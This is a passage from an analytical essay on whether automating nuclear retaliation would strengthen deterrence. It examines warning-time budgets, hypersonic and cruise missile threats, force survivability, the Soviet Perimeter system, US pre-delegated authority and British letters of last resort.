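The condition q × L > G assumes that a country which does not attack loses nothing by waiting. In a crisis this may be false. Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking because it thinks the other may be about to. Let p be the chance, as a rival sees it, that missiles will arrive even if the rival does nothing, and D the extra loss from being hit first instead of striking first. The rival then holds back if

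q × L > G + p × D

Suppose, for illustration, that L and D are both 100 and G is 10. If q is 0.80, the rival holds back as long as it puts p below 0.70, but if q is 0.20, p must be below 0.10. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to make anyone strike first when retaliation is nearly certain, but even moderate fear could be enough when retaliation is doubtful. A rule would raise q but could move p in either direction, and much of the disagreement about stability is over which direction is more likely.

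The optimistic argument is that the rule reassures the country that adopts it. If its leaders no longer fear that one well-aimed strike will leave them unable to respond, they have less need to launch early or to hand launch authority to subordinates in a crisis. Their rival, knowing this, has less to fear from them, so p falls. There is some historical support for this. Horowitz and colleagues note that once the United States and the Soviet Union each had an assured ability to retaliate, both gave preemption a smaller role in their war plans. But that ability depended on forces that could survive an attack. Automation would protect only the command of those forces, and the rival would have to believe that it worked.

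The pessimistic argument is that the rival may read an automatic threat as preparation for a first strike. Suppose a president announces during a crisis that American missiles will now launch without a further order. He may want to protect himself against decapitation, but a president planning to strike first would also want automatic retaliation, to deal with whatever survived on the other side. The rival cannot tell from the announcement alone which he intends. It also knows that any malfunction could now send missiles its way. Both considerations raise p, which is probably already high during a crisis.

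Speed adds to the problem. Johnson argues that although artificial intelligence can give commanders more time by processing information for them, it also quickens the pace of war and leaves less opportunity to notice that an adversary wants to show restraint. Slovic and Lin (2026) also warn, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation in early warning and communications could give decision-makers more time, which suggests that the effect depends on the use. In the 2024 proposal, for example, if faster analysis saves three minutes, manual mode gives those minutes to the president, while automatic mode uses them to launch sooner.

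*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that awareness of the added risks might make decision-makers more cautious when choosing between algorithms and people. That is plausible, but such caution helps mostly by keeping governments from adopting automatic launch at all. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that some uses of AI could be stabilising, but that the risks of greatly accelerating launch decisions, or reducing human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

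A country could also use an automatic threat to protect an act of aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia and announcing that its system will launch if it detects a NATO intervention. This threat would be weak with a human in charge, because Russia's leaders would be inviting their own destruction over Estonia. Automation could make it more believable. Kahn's list of forbidden acts was also meant to extend an automatic threat beyond retaliation for a direct attack. He thought neither superpower would build such a machine, mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the world as it was. That reason does not apply to a country that wants to change its borders.

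Automation may strengthen an aggressor's threat more than a victim's. A president whose country has suffered a massive nuclear attack is already likely to retaliate, so replacing him with a machine makes retaliation only slightly more likely. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a neighbour's territory is unlikely to follow through, so automating the threat could make it much more likely to be carried out. The aggressor would still have to persuade others that the system was real, and would risk destruction if NATO thought the threat was a bluff and defied it.

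Russia might do this whatever the United States decides, as defenders of an American dead hand can argue, but building one would limit how the United States could respond. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces, sanctions on countries that build automatic launch systems, and an international agreement against them. The United States could strengthen its forces either way, but it would have difficulty leading an effort to punish or prohibit systems like its own.

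## Whether faster decisions save the second strike: time and force survival

The case for a faster response starts from how little time the United States would have to respond to a nuclear attack. According to public sources, land-based missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the US coast about 15. In both cases, the tightest deadline is for the US silo missiles, which have to launch before the enemy warheads land.

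### A budget of minutes

This timeline starts when the enemy rockets ignite and assumes that a satellite detects their heat within about one minute. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), warning crews then have three or four minutes to decide whether a launch report is genuine. A first assessment would therefore be ready at about minute 5. Radar would confirm missiles launched from Russian territory at about minute 10.

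Silo missiles also need time to get away after the president decides to launch. According to a 1975 RAND report collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. The figure is old, but the Minuteman is still in the silos. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows only two minutes for launching ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves between 18 and 28 minutes for everything else. Seven minutes seems a safer allowance for the silo missiles, since nearby explosions could still destroy a missile that had just left the ground. The twelve minutes for submarines matter less, because their missiles don't have to leave before the enemy's arrive.

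The president's decision time, D, is then

D = F − w − c − e

where F is the flight time of the attacking missiles, w the time until a usable warning, c the time needed to reach the president and brief him, and e the time from his decision until the silo missiles are safe. The table assumes three minutes for c, for which there is no firm public figure. All times are in minutes.

| Attack on the silos | F | w | c | e | D |
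|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, satellite warning only | 30 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Land-based missiles, satellite and radar | 30 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Submarine missiles, satellite warning only | 15 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The second row agrees with an estimate in The Japan Times (2017) by Bruce Blair, a Princeton disarmament specialist and former missile launch officer, that a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. In the last row, the president has no time. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command already suggested that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. However, an attacker would have to bring several submarines close to the coast, and their movement might give some warning.

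### Which minutes software could save

Software can do little to shorten the first minute, because a rocket has to burn for a while before a satellite can identify it. Nor can software help radar detect a distant missile before it rises above the horizon. Most of e is spent sending the order, turning keys and flying clear of the silo, none of which takes much computing.

Speeding up the crews' assessment is more promising. The 2024 article in War on the Rocks proposes using algorithms to evaluate infrared signatures faster than the present system does. If they cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president's time would rise from 15 minutes to 18 in the first row and from zero to three in the last. His time in the second row would not change, because the radar confirmation would still arrive at minute 10.

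An earlier assessment also relies on less information. At minute 2 the first rockets would still be burning, and the attacker might not have fired the rest. Those first launches may be enough to show that an attack has begun, but the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin describe also has to identify the kind of attack to select a response. If it acts on the first missiles it detects, it may mistake the start of a massive attack for a limited one.

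Better tools for presenting critical information to a president might also shorten the briefing. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, suggested such tools in a study of ways to give leaders more time. They could help in manual mode, though somebody would still have to wake the president and get him to a secure telephone.

Automatic mode removes c and D altogether. When both kinds of sensor are working, this saves 13 minutes against land-based missiles, but the president could have used all 13 and still met the deadline. Against submarine missiles aimed at the silos, automation could launch the silo missiles in time when the president could not. With a warning at minute 5 and seven minutes needed to get them clear, it would finish three minutes before impact. If it also waited for radar, the coastal stations would have to confirm the attack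 by minute 8, which may be possible for missiles launched close by. The added speed therefore helps only against a surprise attack on the silos from close range.

### Whether new weapons shorten the flight

Leaders have less time to respond if new weapons arrive sooner. Lowther and McGiffin's most alarming figure is that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, Wright and Tracy (2024) based their model of such weapons on the X-51A, which the United States flight-tested between 2010 and 2013. These missiles use scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air moving through them faster than sound. With the jet-type fuels suited to military use, scramjets stop producing useful thrust above Mach 7 to 8. Russia's Zircon, which ships and submarines can carry, reportedly flies about 400 kilometres at Mach 5 to 6.

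At Mach 5 to 6 a missile covers roughly 530 to 640 kilometres in six minutes, so the claim is plausible, but only if the launcher is already within a few hundred kilometres of the target. Most of the time is lost because the launcher is so close. Wright and Tracy calculate that gliders, and ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads, would cover the same range faster than the cruise missile. A submarine close enough to hit Washington in six minutes with a Zircon could have threatened the city almost as quickly with older weapons. A missile with a 400-kilometre range, fired from the sea, could not reach the silo fields in Montana, Wyoming or North Dakota.

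Glide vehicles are the hypersonic weapons that can cross oceans. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a simulated glider, based on the experimental American HTV-2, with a ballistic warhead of the same mass, 1,000 kilograms, on the same rocket. The glider takes a shorter path because it stays low, but the air slows it all the way. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere. It usually climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, but it can also fly a lower, shorter path called a depressed trajectory.

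Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory. Used as a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, the same rocket could carry a lighter payload of 500 kilograms 8,500 kilometres in about 21 minutes. That payload is closer to the weight of a modern nuclear warhead. With satellite warning only, the president would have six minutes in the budget above instead of 15. An attacker who mainly wanted speed would do better with a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is older technology.

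Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied to Lowther and McGiffin within weeks in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He rejected as plainly wrong the idea that the new Russian weapons had changed the strategic picture, and said that gliders give leaders more time because they are slower than a traditional ICBM. In Tracy and Wright's model, this is true only when the ICBM flies a depressed trajectory. A glider arrives sooner than an ICBM on the usual arc, but the difference is far too small to support the claim that it leaves a president no time to respond.

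### What the satellites would see

Gliders are hard to hide from heat sensors, which partly answers Lowther and McGiffin's further concern that a glider can conceal its target until the last seconds. The rocket that launches a glider is as bright as an ICBM's, and friction heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000 kelvin. Tracy and Wright compared this glow with what American satellites can detect. The older satellites, in service since the 1970s, could follow a glider that began its glide at 6 kilometres per second for the first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites could follow it for nearly the whole glide. By the time it became too dim for them, it would have slowed so much that it could turn only about 200 kilometres to either side and fly another 400 forward. Its target could still be anywhere in an area the size of Pennsylvania.

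The model's results warrant some caution because it covers one glider and takes the satellites' sensitivity from open sources. The older satellites sit above the equator and may detect as little as half of the glow from a vehicle near the poles, where a Russian glider might well fly.

Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time available for a response. That seems right for satellite warning, but gliders could leave less time after radar confirmation. The curve of the earth hides a low glider from ground radar until it is within a few hundred kilometres. At 3 kilometres per second, it covers 300 kilometres in 100 seconds. Unless its path took it past one of the northern radars, radar would confirm the satellite warning only in the last two minutes or so.

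This would badly affect automatic mode. A rule that waited for both sensors would act too late to save the silo missiles, while one that acted on satellite data alone would lose the cross-check that Lowther and McGiffin cite as a model of redundancy. Gliders therefore leave enough time but make it harder to get good evidence in that time. A faster decision does not improve the evidence, but more sensors in space might, and IDA lists new, resilient sensors among its ways of reducing time pressure.

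Uncertainty about targets is also a bigger problem for software than for people. O'Brien argues that a president would know how many gliders were coming and could judge the scale of the attack from that, even without knowing where each would land. But software that matches an attack to a predetermined response would need to know the targets if the president had chosen one response for an attack on the silos and another for an attack on Washington.

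It is also doubtful that anyone gains much by putting nuclear warheads on these weapons. In *Hypersonic Technology*, an Air Force journal article, Terry and Cone found few advantages. O'Brien thinks Russia wants them in order to penetrate American missile defences, the purpose President Putin has publicly given.

### The missile nobody sees

Cruise missiles are a harder problem because they avoid radar and their launch plumes are small and hard for satellites to detect. Lowther and McGiffin cite the Russian Club-K, which fits a cruise missile launcher into what looks like an ordinary shipping container and can fire from a cargo ship, train or lorry. O'Brien accepts that submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but replies that the danger has existed for decades and was no smaller during the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet submarines might have carried such missiles.

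This reply only partly works, because an old threat can still be serious. But if no sensor detects the missile, w equals F and the warning arrives with the explosion, however fast the software is. Only a rule triggered by an explosion, or by loss of contact with the leadership, could respond to such an attack.

Undetected cruise missiles also threaten the command system much more than the arsenal. An ordinary cruise missile flies at perhaps 900 kilometres an hour, so it needs more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres inland. A few might reach the capital or a command centre undetected, but an attack on all the silos would need hundreds of missiles, and every one would have to stay hidden.

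### What survives if nobody launches early

All this assumes that losing the silo missiles would be a disaster. *United States Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda, Johns and colleagues, 2025), part of the regular Nuclear Notebook series, estimates that the United States deploys about 400 strategic warheads on silo missiles, 970 on submarines and 300 at bomber bases. The following example uses these counts, but its assumptions about the attack are not from the paper. Suppose 12 submarines carry the 970 warheads in equal shares, eight of them are at sea, and a surprise attack destroys every silo, every bomber and the four submarines in port.

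Eight submarines would survive with about 650 warheads, or about 570 if the attacker also found and sank one of them at sea. Launching all the silo missiles before they were hit would raise the total from 650 to 1,050. But 650 warheads could already destroy Russia's or China's main cities, so an attacker willing to accept that retaliation would probably not be deterred by 400 more. Early launch would therefore hardly change L, the loss the attacker expects.

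Lowther and McGiffin can reply that cities are the wrong measure. A president might want to strike the enemy's remaining missiles, which takes more warheads, or keep a reserve against another enemy. They count the arsenals of Russia, China and North Korea together for this reason. On that view, the extra 400 warheads are worth having. But many of the missiles those warheads were meant to destroy would already have left their silos, and a reserve is more useful on a submarine than in a missile that must be launched within minutes or lost. The need for more warheads is therefore a better argument for more survivable weapons than for faster decisions.

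A small arsenal has much less margin for losses. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese arms control specialist Wu Riqiang modelled hypothetical first strikes on China by the Soviet Union and later by the United States. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Deterrence depended heavily on an attacker's uncertainty about whether it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. China has since enlarged its forces considerably, so his results describe an earlier and weaker arsenal.

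A hypothetical country has 20 mobile launchers, each carrying one missile. The table shows what happens if an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

At 90 percent, launching before the attack arrived would let the country fire 20 missiles instead of about two, which missile defences might stop. Early launch multiplies the force by about ten here, compared with a 62 percent gain for the surviving American force in the example above, so speed matters far more to the smaller country. The last column shows how sensitive a small force is to better tracking. The independence assumption is generous, since an attacker with a new way of finding one launcher could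 probably use it to find the others.

The smaller country would benefit from a quick decision only if it had good warning of an attack. The United States and Russia have had early-warning satellites since the 1970s, but Tracy and Wright reported in 2021 that China was still developing its own with Russian help. A country without these satellites might not learn of an attack until its launchers had been hit.

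Russia lies between these cases. It has a large arsenal, but more of it is exposed. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that a proposal to keep only about 500 warheads on high alert on each side would not reduce this risk, because it would hardly change how vulnerable Russian forces were to a first strike. Russian leaders may also have less time than American ones. The physicist Theodore Postol (2024) estimated in a set of slides that radar would give them only seven or eight minutes' warning of an attack by US submarine missiles. If short warning justifies an automatic response, the case for one is stronger in Russia than in the United States.

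### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The American example depends on submarines staying hidden, and artificial intelligence might eventually make them easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz considers several ways this could happen. Seabed sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. Algorithms could plan searches and separate faint signals from noise. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean research programme has tried to train software to track better than people can. On land, drones could also watch missile trucks while software combined their pictures with other intelligence.

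Horowitz doubts that any of this will soon make an attacker confident. Small underwater vehicles have limited power, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard for them to report a submarine's position in real time. Watching even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known channels, would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries as well as better software. A mobile launcher can also drive away while the attacker relays the launcher's position and sends a weapon. At 40 kilometres an hour, it would cover 20 kilometres during a 30-minute missile flight. The attacker would need to track all the launchers at once while their crews tried to hide them.

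If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each of the eight American submarines, independently, the chance of sinking all eight would be about 0.4 percent, and on average four would survive with some 320 warheads. If the chance for each submarine were 90 percent, the chance of sinking all eight would be 43 percent, and the average number of surviving warheads would fall to about 65. The 400 silo missiles would then be most of the usable force, and launching them early could decide whether the country could retaliate effectively. A breakthrough in tracking on that scale would greatly strengthen the case for speed, but nothing in Horowitz's account suggests that one is close.

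Tracking also affects what other countries do. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use artificial intelligence in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. An insecure state may accept the risk of an accident from an unreliable machine to reduce its risk of being disarmed. He expects countries that feel highly vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States.

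Horowitz presents this as a theory, since there is little evidence yet of how militaries will bring newer forms of AI into their nuclear systems. It will also be difficult to test, because he gives another reason an autocrat might automate, which is distrust of his own soldiers, and several of the countries with vulnerable arsenals are also autocracies. The theory also depends on how safe leaders feel. Lowther and McGiffin come from the country with perhaps the most secure submarine force in the world, and they still doubt that it can retaliate.

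If Horowitz is right, the United States may make an automatic launch against itself more likely by getting better at finding a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. American planners might still want that ability, to limit the damage in a war, but they should count a rival's quicker and less careful response among its disadvantages.

### Losing the weapons and losing the command

In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied to critics who he said had misrepresented his argument. His main point was that six hundred warheads under the sea deter nobody if no one can order their use. He worried that senior leaders might not have time to assess an attack, go through their options and send an order before both the peacetime communications and the surviving "thin line" failed. The threats he named were new missiles, cyber operations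 and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics. He also cited a study by retired general David Deptula, former Air Force official William LaPlante and Robert Haddick, which found that the command system had been neglected.

This is a stronger argument than the one about flight times, and O'Brien's comparison of missile speeds does not rebut it. IDA also judged an attack on the national leadership to be the most worrying threat to decision time. The argument also changes the deadline, because the order has to go out before the links to the submarines fail. They could fail soon after the first explosions, even though a submarine might survive for weeks.

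Suppose submarine missiles will hit Washington at minute 15 and land-based missiles will hit the silos at minute 30. With an assessment at minute 5, three minutes to reach the president and one minute to transmit, he has about six minutes to send an order before the capital is destroyed. If he dies before sending one, a successor could still save the silo missiles by deciding before minute 23, which leaves eight minutes to learn that the president is dead, take over and choose. A successor probably could not do all this in time, but an automatic rule could easily act within eight minutes.

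After minute 30 the silos are gone, and the value of a faster decision depends on how long the surviving links to the submarines last. Speed would add little if a commander in an aircraft could still reach the submarines an hour later, but it would matter even for them if all the links failed within minutes. Public sources don't establish how long the links would last, and much of the disagreement between O'Brien and Lowther depends on this point.

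A computer also needs working transmitters to send orders, so its advantage is that it can act before the explosions destroy them. To act that early, it has to rely on a warning. If it waits for the explosions, it needs transmitters that survive them, and a living commander could use those just as well.

O'Brien doubts that software would cope better than people in such conditions. A crisis might begin with conventional fighting that damaged the satellites and networks on which nuclear warning also relies, and an enemy would be feeding false data to whatever still worked. Software would then lack the complete information that a computer has when it plays Go. Lowther answers that critics demand perfection from machines but forgive people for stress, bias and groupthink, and that safety has always come from several layers of protection. He also expects the technology to improve quickly, and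 software can indeed do much more in 2026 than it could in 2019. But even more capable software would still depend on data that might be missing or false.

### Other ways to keep the ability to retaliate

Lowther writes that having less time to respond to an attack may turn "detect, decide, direct" into "decide, detect, direct". But a president can decide in advance in several ways, and not all of them require a launch within minutes. The table compares automatic launch on warning with the main alternatives.

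| Option | If the weapons are in danger | If the command is in danger | Does it have to act on warning alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch on warning | Saves silo missiles if sensors see the attack in time | Can send an order before leaders die or links fail | Yes |
| Mobile or dispersed forces | More weapons survive | Little effect | No |
| Hardened communications and mobile command posts | Little effect | More leaders and links survive | No |
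| Devolved authority | Little effect, unless subordinates may launch on warning | More people can give the order | No |
| Order decided now, executed later | Little effect | An order exists even if the president dies | No |

Mobile or dispersed weapons, such as the road- and rail-mobile ICBMs that Lowther and McGiffin considered, make an attack harder to plan whether or not anyone detects it. Better tracking would weaken that protection. Since the United States already has missile submarines, mobile ICBMs would mostly be insurance against the submarines failing, and at present that danger seems too remote to justify the expense.

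Stronger communications address the more worrying danger. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, a Hudson Institute briefing paper, Christopher Ford (2010) argued that a more survivable command system would make a policy of riding out an attack credible. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight, which would keep a leader safe and in contact for some hours longer. IDA adds that officials can assess damage more reliably and leave more time to work out a response if they settle in advance what they need to know after an attack, and how soon. Lowther doubts that replacing old components with new ones would make the process fast enough, but the process can be slower if leaders and communications links survive.

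Devolved authority, or pre-delegation, would leave the decision to a person even after the leadership was gone. But it would also let more people start a nuclear war, by mistake or on purpose. A government can reduce this risk by allowing them to act only after confirmed nuclear explosions and a lasting loss of contact.

An order can also be written before an attack and take effect afterwards. O'Brien suggests giving submarines a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction that the captain opens if the government appears to have been destroyed. The captain still has to establish that this has happened, since silence could mean a broken aerial. The letter does not help silo missiles survive, but it addresses decapitation without requiring anyone to judge a radar track in four minutes.

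A president could also combine an early order with a late launch. On warning of an attack, he could order the submarines to fire after a delay, for example twelve hours, unless they received a cancellation. The order would go out while the links still worked, which meets Lowther's concern, and he would have half a day to withdraw it if the warning proved false. But if a communications failure blocked the cancellation after a false alarm, the missiles would still launch, so the crews would need independent evidence of nuclear explosions before firing. With that condition, the arrangement would protect retaliation against decapitation about as well as automatic mode would, provided the submarines survived. It would not protect the silo missiles, the only weapons for which the extra speed is essential.

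## Systems and orders that states have prepared in advance

Several governments have arranged to retaliate even if they lose their leaders. During the Cold War, American presidents gave senior officers written authority to act if nobody could reach the White House. Blair (2014) describes such delegation as anathema to Soviet leaders, who wanted to keep control at the top. They instead dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, the original Dead Hand.

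### How Perimeter works

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) explained the launches, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system involved and with US officials who confirmed key details.

The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, began the exercise by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and from then on the station could act on its own. It sent a launch order to a rocket carrying a radio transmitter at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large ICBM, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka.

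In a war, Perimeter would need more than the General Staff's message. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenal, a command centre can order retaliation without the leader only under three conditions. The leader must have authorised it beforehand, probably early in the conflict. Equipment must confirm that the centre has lost contact with him, and detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory. The designers planned to detect explosions by their seismic shock, light and radiation, and some accounts add changes in air density from the blast.

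According to Daily Kos (2009), a political blog and a weak source, three or four duty officers then take over in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. They use a short checklist to determine whether the leader has switched the system on, whether their lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and whether the instruments show nuclear strikes. If all three are true, they may launch. This account resembles the one in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, published the same year.

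They would launch the command rockets, which broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes while flying over the missile fields. Silo missiles that receive the signal can launch without their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

### How automatic it is

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a machine could do all this without the officers. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed many of them for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The head of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while chief of the General Staff, rejected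 it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

General Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the chief of the General Staff, similarly said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that several other officials said the automatic trigger had entered service, for use only in crises. Blair describes a similar system, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automated.

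Surikov is a fairly convincing witness, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. However, he may not have known what the General Staff did later, and Hines wrote up the interview from notes. Korobushin's part in the story is also odd, because he was the officer who had revealed the system's existence to Hines a few months earlier. Some of the confusion may come from the name, since people use "Dead Hand" both for the command rockets, which a person can launch, and for the automatic trigger.

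The book chapter describes a different automatic design, which the Soviets also rejected. The leader would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the system would launch the command rockets by itself unless it received a stop order within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation if the leadership died, while giving a living leader time to cancel after a false alarm. But the stop order might fail to get through, and the Soviets considered that danger when they decided to deploy Perimeter. A delayed launch order to submarines would have the same weakness.

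The chapter concludes that, by all indications, the Soviets never deployed this version and people at a command centre have to order the launch. That is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but there is less evidence than the number of accounts suggests. According to the chapter's notes, there is almost no public information about the Russian command system, and another of Blair's works is a main source. The two accounts share much of the same material but reach different conclusions.

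The bunker officers' freedom to decide also matters. If they only turn keys when the lights come on, as Blair's version implies, they add little judgement to the sensors' report. If they must confirm an attack themselves, they can hesitate, as a general with pre-delegated authority can. Either way, they could refuse to act, which no one could do with Surikov's trigger.

### Automation in the ordinary Soviet system

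Soviet engineers also built automation into the normal launch procedure, partly to prevent launches. A leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal, which could not cause a launch by itself. To strike first, he and his defence minister would together have had to order a command post to create the signal by hand.

The Soviet satellite warning system limited the operator's part in assessing a warning. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) recounts that the system was going to have a visual channel, through which an operator could judge the situation for himself, but its designers later removed it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had developed and repeatedly tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and his performance depended on his emotional state. Lowther has defended automation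 in much the same way. The operator could still object that a warning was mistaken, as the duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Soviet practice thus supports both sides of the American debate. The engineers trusted software to recognise an attack, the task that most worries critics of automatic mode. But its warnings went to leaders, who still had to decide whether to launch.

### Whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders calmer

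Perimeter may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning. A leader who heard of incoming missiles could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the officers would have no reason to act. If it was real and he died, the officers could still retaliate.

Soviet leaders had particular reason to want a command system that could survive an attack. Nearly all the officials in the Pentagon's study believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Surikov said the most knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted their forces and communications could ride out an attack and respond effectively, "if at all". He said this was the main reason they favoured striking first if an attack seemed imminent, though other officials denied that preemption was ever official doctrine. A command system that could survive would have weakened the case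 for preemption.

However, Perimeter did not protect the missiles, so a leader who wanted to use the many in silos still had to launch early. The Soviet Union adopted launch on warning (Blair 2014), and the book chapter describes it as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Perimeter may have made it easier to ignore a doubtful warning, but it did not replace launch on warning. None of the officials in these accounts describes a crisis in which Perimeter made a leader more patient.

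Secrecy limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent. The Americans saw the 1984 test but didn't understand its purpose, and Blair's article appeared almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The General Staff may have kept quiet for military reasons, since the Americans could have targeted the bunker, the antennas and the command rockets if they had known about them. The Soviets seem to have valued Perimeter more as insurance against the loss of their leaders than as a threat.

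### Whether it works today

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily on modernising Perimeter. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin describes it as a duplicate of the ordinary command system, for use if an attack destroys the original. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was.

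Russia therefore very probably keeps some form of Perimeter in service, but how it works now is much less certain. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software is at its centre, but calls it unconfirmed and says that most of what is said about the system is rumour. Karakayev's statement does not settle whether officers still take the last step, and a commander would have good reason to say that his deterrent works even if it did not.

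### American authority to retaliate without the president

Declassified documents show the American arrangement much more clearly. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had sole authority over nuclear weapons, authorised others in advance to use them. According to the National Security Archive, he began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of US territory and later supported broader instructions. He issued an authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions by early 1959, subject to later revision.

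Under these rules, top commanders could retaliate if an attack struck the United States and nobody could reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, these commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published with deletions, contains the Atlantic commander's instructions for what to do once he had authenticated that a nuclear attack had occurred. He also had to warn the crews of manned forces that a recall order might reach them before they reached their targets. A 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

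Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson gave up more control over nuclear weapons in air defence, where a mistake was less likely to lead to war. The National Security Archive describes them as willing to authorise "the almost automatic use of nuclear weapons for defensive purposes", such as against incoming bombers, while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. An air-defence weapon fired by mistake would have exploded over or near the United States, which would have been terrible but need not have started a war, whereas a mistaken strike on the Soviet Union very probably would have.

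These triggers closely resemble Perimeter's, as Blair himself notes. Both arrangements depended on loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions. But the American arrangement relied on a general's judgement, which made it less vulnerable to a faulty sensor but increased the risk from a reckless officer.

The United States kept the instructions secret as well. When the Archive obtained the first documents in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that specialists had long assumed such authority existed but had never seen it publicly documented. Soviet planners may have assumed the same, in which case the unannounced authority could still have deterred them a little. Blair believed that versions of the arrangement lasted until at least the mid-1980s. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements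 remained, but the White House would not comment.

The United States also had command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The Air Force fitted a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters in place of warheads and kept them ready from 1967 until 1991. If the usual links had failed, a crew could have recorded a launch order and fired one of the rockets, which would have broadcast the order to bombers, other aircraft and missile crews over a wide area. The rocket could not produce an order by itself, and the crews who received one would still have had to turn their keys. Perimeter combined this kind of backup for broken communications with a provision for missing leaders, which the United States handled separately through pre-delegation.

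### The British letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, to be opened only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and a designated deputy. According to the usual accounts, the prime minister can tell the commanders to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to put their submarines under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

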